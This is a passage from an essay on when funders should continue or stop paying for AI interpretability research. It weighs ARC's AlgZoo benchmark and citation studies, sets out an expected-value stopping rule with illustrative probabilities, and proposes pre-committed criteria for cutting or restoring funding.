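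ARC's work could do more to refute a later payoff than to confirm one. If researchers can't explain a model with 432 parameters, they are unlikely to fully explain one with billions, and ARC regards success on AlgZoo as practically a prerequisite for doing so. But success would remove only one obstacle, and it might not favour explanations that people can read, since ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not" interpretability. Partial tools such as probes don't depend on success on AlgZoo.

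### Citations as a record of influence

Funders could look at what became of old work instead of watching for early signs in new work. Marius Mosbach and colleagues did this for language research in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). Orgad and colleagues use that study as evidence that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit those papers with a practical change.

This is mild evidence against a later payoff, because some of the older papers had already had years to become useful. It is only mild partly because citations are a poor record of use. An engineer may change a training run after reading a paper and never publish anything, and a researcher may cite a paper out of politeness. Concepts can also reach practice indirectly, as when an account of how models store facts led other people to methods for editing them. And a study from 2024 provides little evidence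 about the tools that developers have used in audits since then.

Citation counts therefore seem a weak guide to practical value. A more useful study would take a set of interpretability papers and ask each paper's authors, on publication, to name a decision the work should change within three years. Someone else would then check whether the work had changed that decision, by asking developers as well as reading papers. Comparing the results with those for behavioural testing papers would show whether interpretability is unusually slow or whether most research has little traceable effect.

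### When to stop

The research is worth continuing while *P* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *P* is the probability that the defender is right, *V* is the value of the research in that case and *c* is its cost. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a starting probability of 50 per cent falls to 32 per cent after one failed test, 18 after two, 9 after three and just under 5 after four. Someone who thinks the payoff would be worth five times the cost should therefore stop after two failures, while someone who thinks it would be worth twenty times the cost should stop after four.

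This is why Gao can reasonably continue for longer than a funder who values the prize less. But this reasoning doesn't justify continuing forever unless the prize is considered practically unlimited, and then it would justify almost any research on AI risk. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so four failures of the same tool on similar models should count as little more than one.

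Each route to a later payoff needs its own rule for when to cut funding. If auditors with internal access lose a fair test, funders have a reason to spend less on white-box auditing, but not to abandon research on how training changes a model. After one failed test, a funder might decline to start large new projects on that route. After a second, it could move most of the staff to other work and pay a small group to maintain the tools, since developers may need them quickly if models start failing in a new way.

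The rule should list in advance the events that would justify another attempt. One good candidate is the loss of a baseline, such as when developers adopt models whose reasoning nobody can read. A new tool could also qualify if it had already done better on a smaller test. The claim that a failed test came too early should not qualify unless its supporters made it before they saw the result.

AlgZoo suggests a specific deadline for work on complete understanding. Funders could decide now to stop paying for projects whose value depends on fully explaining a frontier model if no method matches sampling on the 432-parameter model by the end of 2028. Two more years without success would be stronger evidence than two years were in the past, because AI systems can already do some of the mathematics involved, as the December counterexample shows.

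Sceptics should commit themselves too. With the same figures, two independent successes would raise a 50 per cent chance to 94 per cent, and a funder who had cut the work after earlier disappointments should then restore its funding.
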